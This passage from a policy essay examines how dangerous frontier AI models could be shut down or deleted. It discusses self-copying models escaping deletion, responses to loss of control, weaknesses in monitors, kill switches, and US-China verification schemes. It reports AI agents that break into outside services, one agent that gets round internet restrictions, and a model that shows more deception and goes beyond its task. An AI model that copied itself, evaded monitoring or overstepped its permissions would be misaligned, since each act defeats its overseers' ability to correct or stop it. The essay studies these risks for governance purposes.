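because either the first search finds the copy, or it misses and investigators have to eliminate both the copy and its new twin in the searches that remain. After six searches x is about 62%, so the chance of eliminating all three families is only about 24%.

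| Where the weights are | Chance that every copy is gone after six months |
|---|---|
| With the developer and its partners only | 90% |
| Also with a thief, who holds three copies | 78% |
| Also in three places where the model has copied itself | 21% |

Persistent searching works against the thief. But the investigators' chance of success against the self-copying model never rises above about 27%, however long they search, unless they improve their searches enough to find at least half of the copies each time.

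The thief in this example is also unusually easy to deal with because he never makes another copy. If the developer had published the weights and 1,000 people had downloaded them, the same 95% chance of finding each copy would give less than one chance in a billion billion of finding them all. Governments could still stop companies from selling access to a published model, but that would only reduce its use.

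A real frontier model couldn't double every month for long, because each running copy needs many expensive chips and whoever supplies them might notice. AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026, but keeping a lasting copy of the weights elsewhere is much harder. Still, the doubling example suggests that a threat of deletion is several times weaker against a model that can already copy itself. People would have to enforce the condition while the developer still held every copy.

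### Responding after control is lost

If a model has escaped, turning off the developer's service is no longer enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how people might respond to catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It plans a response only for cases where control can be regained, since by definition no response would work in the others.

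The paper sorts incidents into three classes by the measures they justify. Class 0 covers anything people can handle locally, up to shutting down one data centre. Class 1 justifies restrictions on shared infrastructure, such as whole regions of a cloud service or parts of the internet. Class 2 justifies governments shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity, on a wide scale. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond three data centres.

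Containment comes first and aims only to stop the AI from operating freely, so the AI may survive in a confined state. Neutralisation then has to remove the threat before anyone relaxes the restrictions, because a dormant copy could start up again. The last stage, recovery, restores services and repairs the damage. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by its speed, but also by whether democratic government survives and people keep the freedom to change their approach.

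Much of that damage could come from the response. A few days without digital networks could break supply chains, and a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures is justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. That seems too late for an AI that is still spreading. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $50 billion, and the incident has cost $2 billion so far but has a 10% chance of growing to $1 trillion. If the shutdown would work, the expected loss from waiting is about $100 billion, twice the cost of the shutdown. For Class 2, the paper instead compares the harm from the measures with the threat, which is probably the better test for Class 1 too.

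The right speed depends on the cause. Some incidents are accidents, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. They trip automatically, and people can reset them once they have found the fault. Against an AI that is working to undermine human control, he recommends deliberate steps of rising severity, with more senior officials authorising each successive step. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

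OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. These can only be as reliable as the monitoring that triggers them, which is still patchy. When Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Under Gruetzemacher's plan, each step against a hostile AI stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, but the paper largely doesn't address verification. The only method it calls surefire is keeping some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the networks and computers would be nearly surefire, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

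### Why deletion is hard to prove

An inspector who watches an engineer erase a file or shred a disk sees only one copy destroyed. Making another copy would have left the original unchanged, so she can't detect the extra copy by looking for something missing. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out and investigate any shortfall.

A search that finds nothing does still count for something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has kept a hidden copy, and that a search would find it 70% of the time. After a clean search, the chance that a copy exists falls to

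(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%.

A second clean search of the same quality would lower it to about 2%, but only if its errors were independent of the first search's. The same condition applies to repeated tests of a model.

Preservation is much easier to prove than deletion, because a developer that claims to have kept a model can run it in front of a witness. Under conditional tolerance, people can therefore show that they kept a promise to preserve a model's weights, but they can never fully show that they carried out a threat to destroy them.

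### What American regulators have accepted as proof

The closest precedent comes from privacy law, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has made several companies destroy models built from improperly obtained data. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) traces the remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC ordered the deletion of the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. Between 2021 and 2023 it imposed similar terms on Everalbum, Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo.

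The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and developed face-recognition technology, 90 days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric data. Similar wording in an order against a frontier model would cover nearly identical models that a narrower order would miss. As proof, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and swear that it had deleted the material once that duty ended.

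The FTC could also demand more records within ten days, interview willing employees and have its staff pose as customers. These powers would normally last 20 years. But the order didn't require an independent expert to search the company's computers.

Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed its compliance report in May 2022. The company covered all three of its deletion duties in one sentence, confirming that it had submitted the required statements on time. The report contains no technical evidence of deletion, but it has a long appendix of signed forms in which employees acknowledge receiving a copy of the order.

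The FTC required more of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on its customers. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, again with a sworn statement. It had 60 days to identify the outsiders that had received copies, instruct them to delete the copies and demand written confirmation. A developer would have to do much the same with its cloud partners. But the order exempted copies held by government bodies, and Rite Aid could not be sure of getting the confirmation it demanded. According to an FTC press release, Rite Aid also had to obtain independent assessments, but these covered its information security programme.

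Sworn statements protect fairly well against lying, because a named executive can go to prison for perjury and employees who know the truth can come forward. But sworn statements don't protect against honest mistakes. A chief executive could truthfully swear that her staff had deleted every copy they knew of while a stolen one sat on a server abroad. The FTC could accept that risk because a leftover face-recognition model is a privacy violation, whereas a leftover copy of a dangerous frontier model could undo the shutdown.

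The proof was weaker still in a case from April 2026. Clarifai, an AI company, had obtained three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014 and trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid and didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, but gave its assurance about deleting the models to the office of Representative Lori Trahan. Clarifai didn't respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

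The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deleting data and algorithms is viewed as one of "the more extreme measures". The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). That December, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI company (Krawiec, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). The agency still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it finalised an order against Illuminate, an education company, but the terms listed in National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* cover personal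 information and don't mention models.

For a frontier model, better proof would require records that start long before any shutdown order. The developer could log every copy of the weights from the end of training onwards, have a second person sign for each one, and let an outside auditor compare the log with what is in storage. Inspectors would then know how many copies they should see destroyed. The log would not include stolen copies, so the developer would also need evidence that nobody had taken the weights.

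### Could the switch itself be the danger?

If a developer can stop a model everywhere within minutes, so can anyone who gains control of the shutdown switch. A group of lawyers and technologists argue in the Washington Examiner that requiring such a switch wouldn't fix the problem its supporters worry about and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

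If hospitals and power companies all relied on one model, an intruder or an angry employee could use its shutdown switch to disrupt all of them at once. Good design doesn't entirely remove this risk, and one safeguard can make it worse. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker that disconnects the system by default when the breaker is tampered with, so that an AI can't avoid shutdown by disabling it. But a human saboteur could then cause an outage just by damaging the breaker.

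The bill's sponsors reply that a switch is necessary because AI systems may "even resist human intervention". They could add that developers already have most of this power without the law, as the June shutdown showed, and that an intruder with the same access could presumably use it too. A legal duty might make such an intruder more dangerous by making shutdowns faster and more complete. The AI Kill Switch Act limits this added danger by leaving the controls with the company, so an attacker can't use a government system to stop every developer's models at once.

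Whether a shutdown switch is worth having depends on how often people would misuse it and how often they would need it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone misuses the switch and causes a $5 billion outage. The expected cost is $100 million a year. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of an AI incident that would do $200 billion of damage, and that the switch raises the chance of stopping it in time from 50% to 80%. The expected benefit is 0.005 × 0.3 × $200 billion, or $300 million a year, so the switch is worthwhile. If the chance of such an incident were only 0.1%, the benefit would fall to $60 million a year, and critics would be right that the switch isn't worth having.

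Nobody knows these probabilities, but people can reduce the harm from misuse. A developer could require two people to approve a full shutdown, and hospitals could keep a backup for the work the model does. The switch should only stop the model, and deletion should require a separate, much slower procedure, so that an intruder who got hold of the switch couldn't permanently destroy the model.

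## Can companies and states hold each other to the same conditions?

A developer that ends its own dangerous model loses the income from it and protects nobody from a rival's equally dangerous one. Suppose two companies each gain 8 from running such a model, and each running model brings an expected loss of 5 to each company. If both run, each ends up with 8 − 10 = −2. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one runs, it gets 8 − 5 = 3 and the other gets −5. Each company is better off running its model whatever its rival does, so both run and end up worse off than if both had stopped.

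An agreement to stop can survive only if parties expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. If the others catch a party cheating in secret with probability d and impose a penalty F, that party's expected payoff is 3 − d × F, compared with 0 for complying. Deterring cheating therefore requires a detection rate above 30% if the penalty is 10, or above 75% if it is 4.

Within one country, a government can inspect rival companies and fine any that cheat. No authority can do that to the United States and China, so they would have to inspect and punish each other. Pausing first, without waiting for the other, wouldn't give either country much time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both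 countries paused and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that each side would need good reason to believe that the other's known AI systems lack the dangerous ability, or at least the tendency to use it, and that the other has no highly capable systems beyond those. Checking the known systems requires access to the models, and ruling out unknown ones requires searching the whole country for computing power. If the agreement also requires a state to delete a model, its rival has to accept that nobody can fully prove the deletion.

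### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

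The main rule limits arithmetic operations in training. The coalition would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and some models that anyone can download already exceed the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

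To enforce this, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. In the monitored facilities, inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, to check whether they were training a new model or just running an old one. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the need for inspections.

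The limit of 16 chips seems to work well against a single laboratory cheating alone. An H100 at half its peak speed does roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do some training it should have reported, but it couldn't get far past the ban. A hundred such laboratories working together would have 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, and could reach 10^24 in two weeks, though slow connections between them would slow them down somewhat. Each site would look legal on its own, so inspectors would have to notice that the sites were working together.

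The coalition would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit on computation would soon allow much more capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of progress at once. The coalition would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general AI but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and have inspectors check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence of secret research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which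 makes monitoring them feasible, though unpleasant.

Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. The coalition could offer countries that joined security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If members found a country working towards superintelligence anyway, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could move on to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

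| Violation | What could catch it | How it could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| A banned training run in a known data centre | Inspectors with access to the chips | The operator disguises training as ordinary use |
| A secret data centre | Sales records, electricity use, spies, short-notice inspections | The state bought the chips before tracking began and protects the site |
| Many small clusters working together | Purchase records, whistleblowers | Each cluster is within the limit |
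| Secret research on better methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, checks on approved runs | A small group works on paper or on ordinary computers |
| A project in a non-member country | Export controls, intelligence | The country makes its own chips |
| A member openly leaves and starts training | Everyone sees it | Nobody misses it, but the others may act too late |

The weakness in the last row is probably the most serious. The draft lets existing chips keep running, so a country that left could begin training immediately. With 100,000 H100s, it could do 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, in about three weeks. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that fast. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification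 and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, and because people want to keep using today's AI.

The draft also bans new training but doesn't end any existing model. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. They wrote this before OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. If those models are that dangerous, the draft came too late to prevent their training. It could stop a rival from training another such model, but it contains no procedure for making the rival shut down one it already has.

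Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers. They say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### Putting the limit in the hardware

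The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rely less on inspectors and more on the chips. His proposal, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would require companies to report any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train and run, or that runs at more than 10^18 operations a second. It would set hard limits of 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 a second. The total limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and it also counts the computation used to run the model. The speed limit is roughly what 200,000 H100s can do at half their peak.

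The limits differ so much because they have different aims. Aguirre's caps are meant to rule out runaway superintelligence. He would handle less extreme systems with licensing, and with strict legal liability for AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. MIRI wants AI development to stop well before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research.

Aguirre compares the hardware controls to those that make a stolen phone useless. A chip could check its own location, or refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used in a training run. The most relevant control here is metering, in which a regulator would license a certain amount of computation and the chip would stop when that ran out unless the regulator renewed the licence. If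 each licence covered a week of work, a model would stop within a week of the regulator refusing to renew it, even if the developer wanted the model to continue.

This is the only design here that could shut down a running model against its owner's wishes. It would also fit the earlier suggestion that a model should stop by default unless someone renews its permission. But someone has to control the renewals, and neither China nor the United States would run its economy on chips the other could turn off. If both had to approve every licence, either could shut down the other's AI during a trade dispute. If each licensed its own chips, neither could stop the other's models, although they could still exchange records.

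Aguirre thinks his plan is practical because so few companies make advanced chips, and he says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that a more flexible kind of hardware control might still take several years to develop. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip's owner could decline to update the chip's software, which is one reason they want inspectors to know where every chip is.

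The number of chipmakers may not stay small either. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind. If they catch up, an agreement enforced through American and allied chipmakers will no longer reach them, so Chinese factories will have to build in the same controls.

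### What chips can and can't report

Chip records can show how much computing someone did, where, and with how many connected chips. Combined with proof of the training run, they might also show which code and data went into a model. Aguirre would limit reports to figures like these and give overseers no direct access to the data or the model. Such reports are much easier for a rival to accept than an inspection, because a government can reveal that it did 10^26 operations without revealing how.

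But the reports don't show what the resulting model can do. Two runs of 10^25 operations look the same in the reports even if one produces a weather forecaster and the other a system that breaks into banks. Aguirre himself describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The records also can't show what a model tends to do. Even if a state let its rival test a model's refusals, anyone with the weights could cheaply train them away later. Patell and Guest point out that the state might therefore also have to prove that it hadn't changed the model since the test.

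The earlier draft rule would end a model for its conduct, such as trying to disable monitoring. A government could apply that rule to its own companies because it can demand their logs. The rule would be much harder to apply to a rival state, which would want to keep its logs secret. Rival states are therefore likely to end up with a cruder condition based on computation.

### Threatening to break a rival's project

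*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, proposes that states could restrain each other without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The three think AI superpowers are already in this standoff, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

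The threat resembles conditional tolerance between states, in which each accepts the other's AI as long as it stays below some level. It works only if each state can tell when the other has crossed that level. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is computing. A state could miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or attack a large commercial project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect espionage to provide much of the missing information, and they want states to make their data centres somewhat transparent. Both would help, though transparency brings back some of the inspections that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

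Timing may be a bigger problem. Sabotage has to come after the project looks dangerous and before it succeeds. Suppose that period lasts six months, and a rival needs two months to discover the project and two more to agree on a response, which leaves two months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the six months shrink to three and the attack comes a month too late. The authors are most worried about AIs that take over AI research and improve rapidly, so they are relying on the threat in the case where there is least time to act on it. A state could attack earlier, on weaker evidence, but it would attack more harmless projects.

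Sabotage is also much better at stopping training than at ending a finished model, because the owner could run a surviving copy of the weights on other chips.

Attacking data centres could also start a war. Many people would see an attack on a data centre in Texas or Guizhou as an act of war, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose that states agree on a ladder of steps, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one, and build data centres away from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, but that might make a government more willing to order one. Experts disagree widely on whether states would go this far. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

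A state has less reason to sabotage its rival if nobody can control a superintelligence, since the rival would be endangering itself too. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have moved towards this view. He wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both governments believed that, each would have its own reason to stop, and the main task would be to convince each that the other had stopped too. A government that thinks it could control such a system has a strong reason to continue and to worry about who builds one first.

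### Can a powerful state promise restraint?

Sabotage is tempting because a state fears what its rival would do with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest look for ways to reduce that fear. They call threatening another country's survival "trampling", and ask how the United States could credibly promise not to do it if it acquired AI powerful enough to make it possible.

Their appendix contains a game in which the rival decides whether to start a war before the United States gets that power. The rival loses c in a war and loses more, V, if it lets the United States continue and then gets trampled. If it thinks the chance of being trampled is t, it has reason to attack when

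t × V > c.

Suppose that V is 100 and c is 20, so the rival attacks if t is above 20%. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. That makes t 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, so the rival attacks. If American promises lowered the 80% to 60%, t would fall to 18% and the rival would not attack. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, where the rival is uncertain, than about one where it is sure what will happen, because an imperfect promise can be enough to prevent an attack.

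In a later defence of deterrence, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja didn't consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust. Both pairs could be partly right in this example, because the rival still thinks it more likely than not that the United States would abuse the power, but it no longer attacks.

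Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't build trust, however, because an aggressive state would also pay, and has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. A public promise works in the game only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from trampling. That is hard to arrange, because the United States might gain so much power that other countries could no longer punish it. It could also change its mind or elect someone else, so a rival that trusts the president in 2026 still has to worry about who will be president in 2030.

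A rival could verify some things much more easily than others. It can read American law, so it would know if a first strike required Congress's consent, but it couldn't be sure that a president would obey. It could check whether the United States had appointed officials with a record of restraint, though not how they would behave with unprecedented power. It could read a developer's published rules and see that they required its models to respect other countries' sovereignty, but it couldn't easily tell whether the models followed those rules, or whether the military had a version of the models without them.

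The most easily verified option is probably to put chips in escrow, leaving them with a third party as security. The United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Inspectors can count the chips, and the host can see whether they are still there. But the United States might take them back by force, and nobody knows how many would be enough. A stock of chips that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The host would also have some leverage, which it might abuse.

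Some other options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A weapon could have a built-in lock so that it fires only after an enemy attack. A rival would have to verify the lock on every weapon and confirm that nobody could remove it and that there were no unlocked replacements. A lock that stops a missile from entering certain countries would be easier to check, because it depends only on the missile's location. The United States could also connect important military data centres to a kill switch that turns off their power if the country strikes first. That would make the punishment automatic, but a false signal could disable the country's defences even if it hadn't struck first. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these three arrangements today.

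### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are talking about AI but haven't agreed on any threshold or inspections. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted there supported the talks partly because these could reveal what China was doing and where it was vulnerable. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

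Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in Washington later that month, agreeing to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is less dramatic than it sounds, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

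Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides planned to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and to create a direct line for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the line was working yet. There seems to be no public report of a formal session of the dialogue that month.

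Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation.

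Shared testing methods could still be useful. If both countries used the same tests, each could interpret the other's warnings, and they could later agree on a threshold for the results. An incident line might stop either side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. Both measures would fit the early, confidence-building stage of MIRI's plan, but neither would detect a secret project or penalize a government for having one.

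The two countries' dispute over chips is also growing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures. MIRI's plan would apply export controls to countries outside a coalition that China would co-lead, although China is the main target of the current controls. Washington has good reasons to slow a military rival, but each new restriction gives China another reason to build chips that no joint system could track. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which leaves little room for international inspectors.

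The broader relationship has become calmer. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation" of China or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Patell and Guest would treat this assurance as weak evidence, because a government can make one without committing to anything. Military officers from both countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and dangerous encounters at sea. But progress had been slow even on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September summit and the two militaries were still working on. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the December G20 summit in Miami, but nobody had yet publicly confirmed that the AI incident line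 was working.

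## Would the people who hold the switch use it?

Developers have used it when they had fairly little to lose. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release. But there seems to be no public case of a developer choosing to shut down a widely used frontier model because it judged the model too dangerous. A developer would lose far more by doing that, and the loss grows as more businesses come to depend on the model.

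### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

Schelling described the basic weakness of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who makes a threat promises to do something they would rather not do when the time comes. A bank that threatens to bankrupt a large borrower would lose its own loan by following through, so the borrower may doubt that the bank means it.

Suppose a government says it will shut down a certain AI if the AI crosses a threshold. The AI later crosses it, and officials think there is a 5% chance of a $400 billion disaster if they leave it running. A shutdown would therefore avoid an expected loss of $20 billion. Let r be the chance of the disaster, L the loss, and D the cost of doing without the AI. Officials who weigh only these costs will act when

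r × L > D.

In the first year, few people use the AI and D is $2 billion, so officials would carry out the threat. If D doubles each year as hospitals, banks and software companies build the AI into their work, it reaches $16 billion in the fourth year and $32 billion in the fifth, and from then on officials would leave the AI running. Anyone can work out in the first year that the threat will no longer be credible by the fifth, so a developer that wants to cross the threshold has a reason to wait.

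In the example, the danger stays constant. A more capable AI could also do more damage, and if the expected harm doubled every year too, the threat to shut it down would stay believable. But people can see the losses from a shutdown in detail, down to the number of cancelled operations, while experts dispute estimates of the harm it would prevent.

A developer has even less reason to use the switch, because it would lose the income from the AI but would probably pay for only part of a disaster. A developer that expected to bear a tenth of the harm in the example would keep the AI running if shutting it down meant losing more than $2 billion in profit.

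Schelling's answer was the commitment device. An army can burn the bridge behind it so it can't retreat. A few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin couldn't have held the city against a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. People can also hand the decision to an agent with different incentives. Schelling noted that an insurance company's threat to sue is more believable than a private citizen's, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next case. They can also break one large threat into many small ones and build a record by carrying out the first few.

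If the officials faced a penalty F for failing to act, their condition for acting would become r × L + F > D. In the fifth year, F would have to exceed $12 billion, and someone would have to be willing to impose it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work in August because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI didn't name, and because early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the break-in the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model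 learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

The company seems to have done this without an order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI never threatened to give Astra up. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that even while OpenAI was pausing the work, it said it would eventually release the model. It did so on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Astra was an expensive product, the result of the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

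Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model, which it hasn't publicly named, that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that it did the same to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but, unlike the deactivated model, had customers. In its defence, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident.

The next pause began after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved,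 even though the training process had correctly penalised what it did.

That decision is close to conditional tolerance, because OpenAI ended a model's development over its conduct. The way the run stopped is less encouraging. It should have stopped automatically but didn't, which according to Business Standard caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts applied, staff exceeded it by about two hours on a run that no customer was using.

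OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The company had planned an October release, but in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent on hard tasks and keeping it within its limits. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

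OpenAI withheld this version indefinitely, but it reportedly planned to keep the base model, which is the model before any training beyond pretraining, and train it further. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only the extra income an upgrade would have brought.

Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. In mid-August the company was insisting that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It appears to have done this because it discovered that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests,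 a finding it made public in July. The pause covered certain kinds of training and didn't mark any particular model for shutdown. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after that disclosure.

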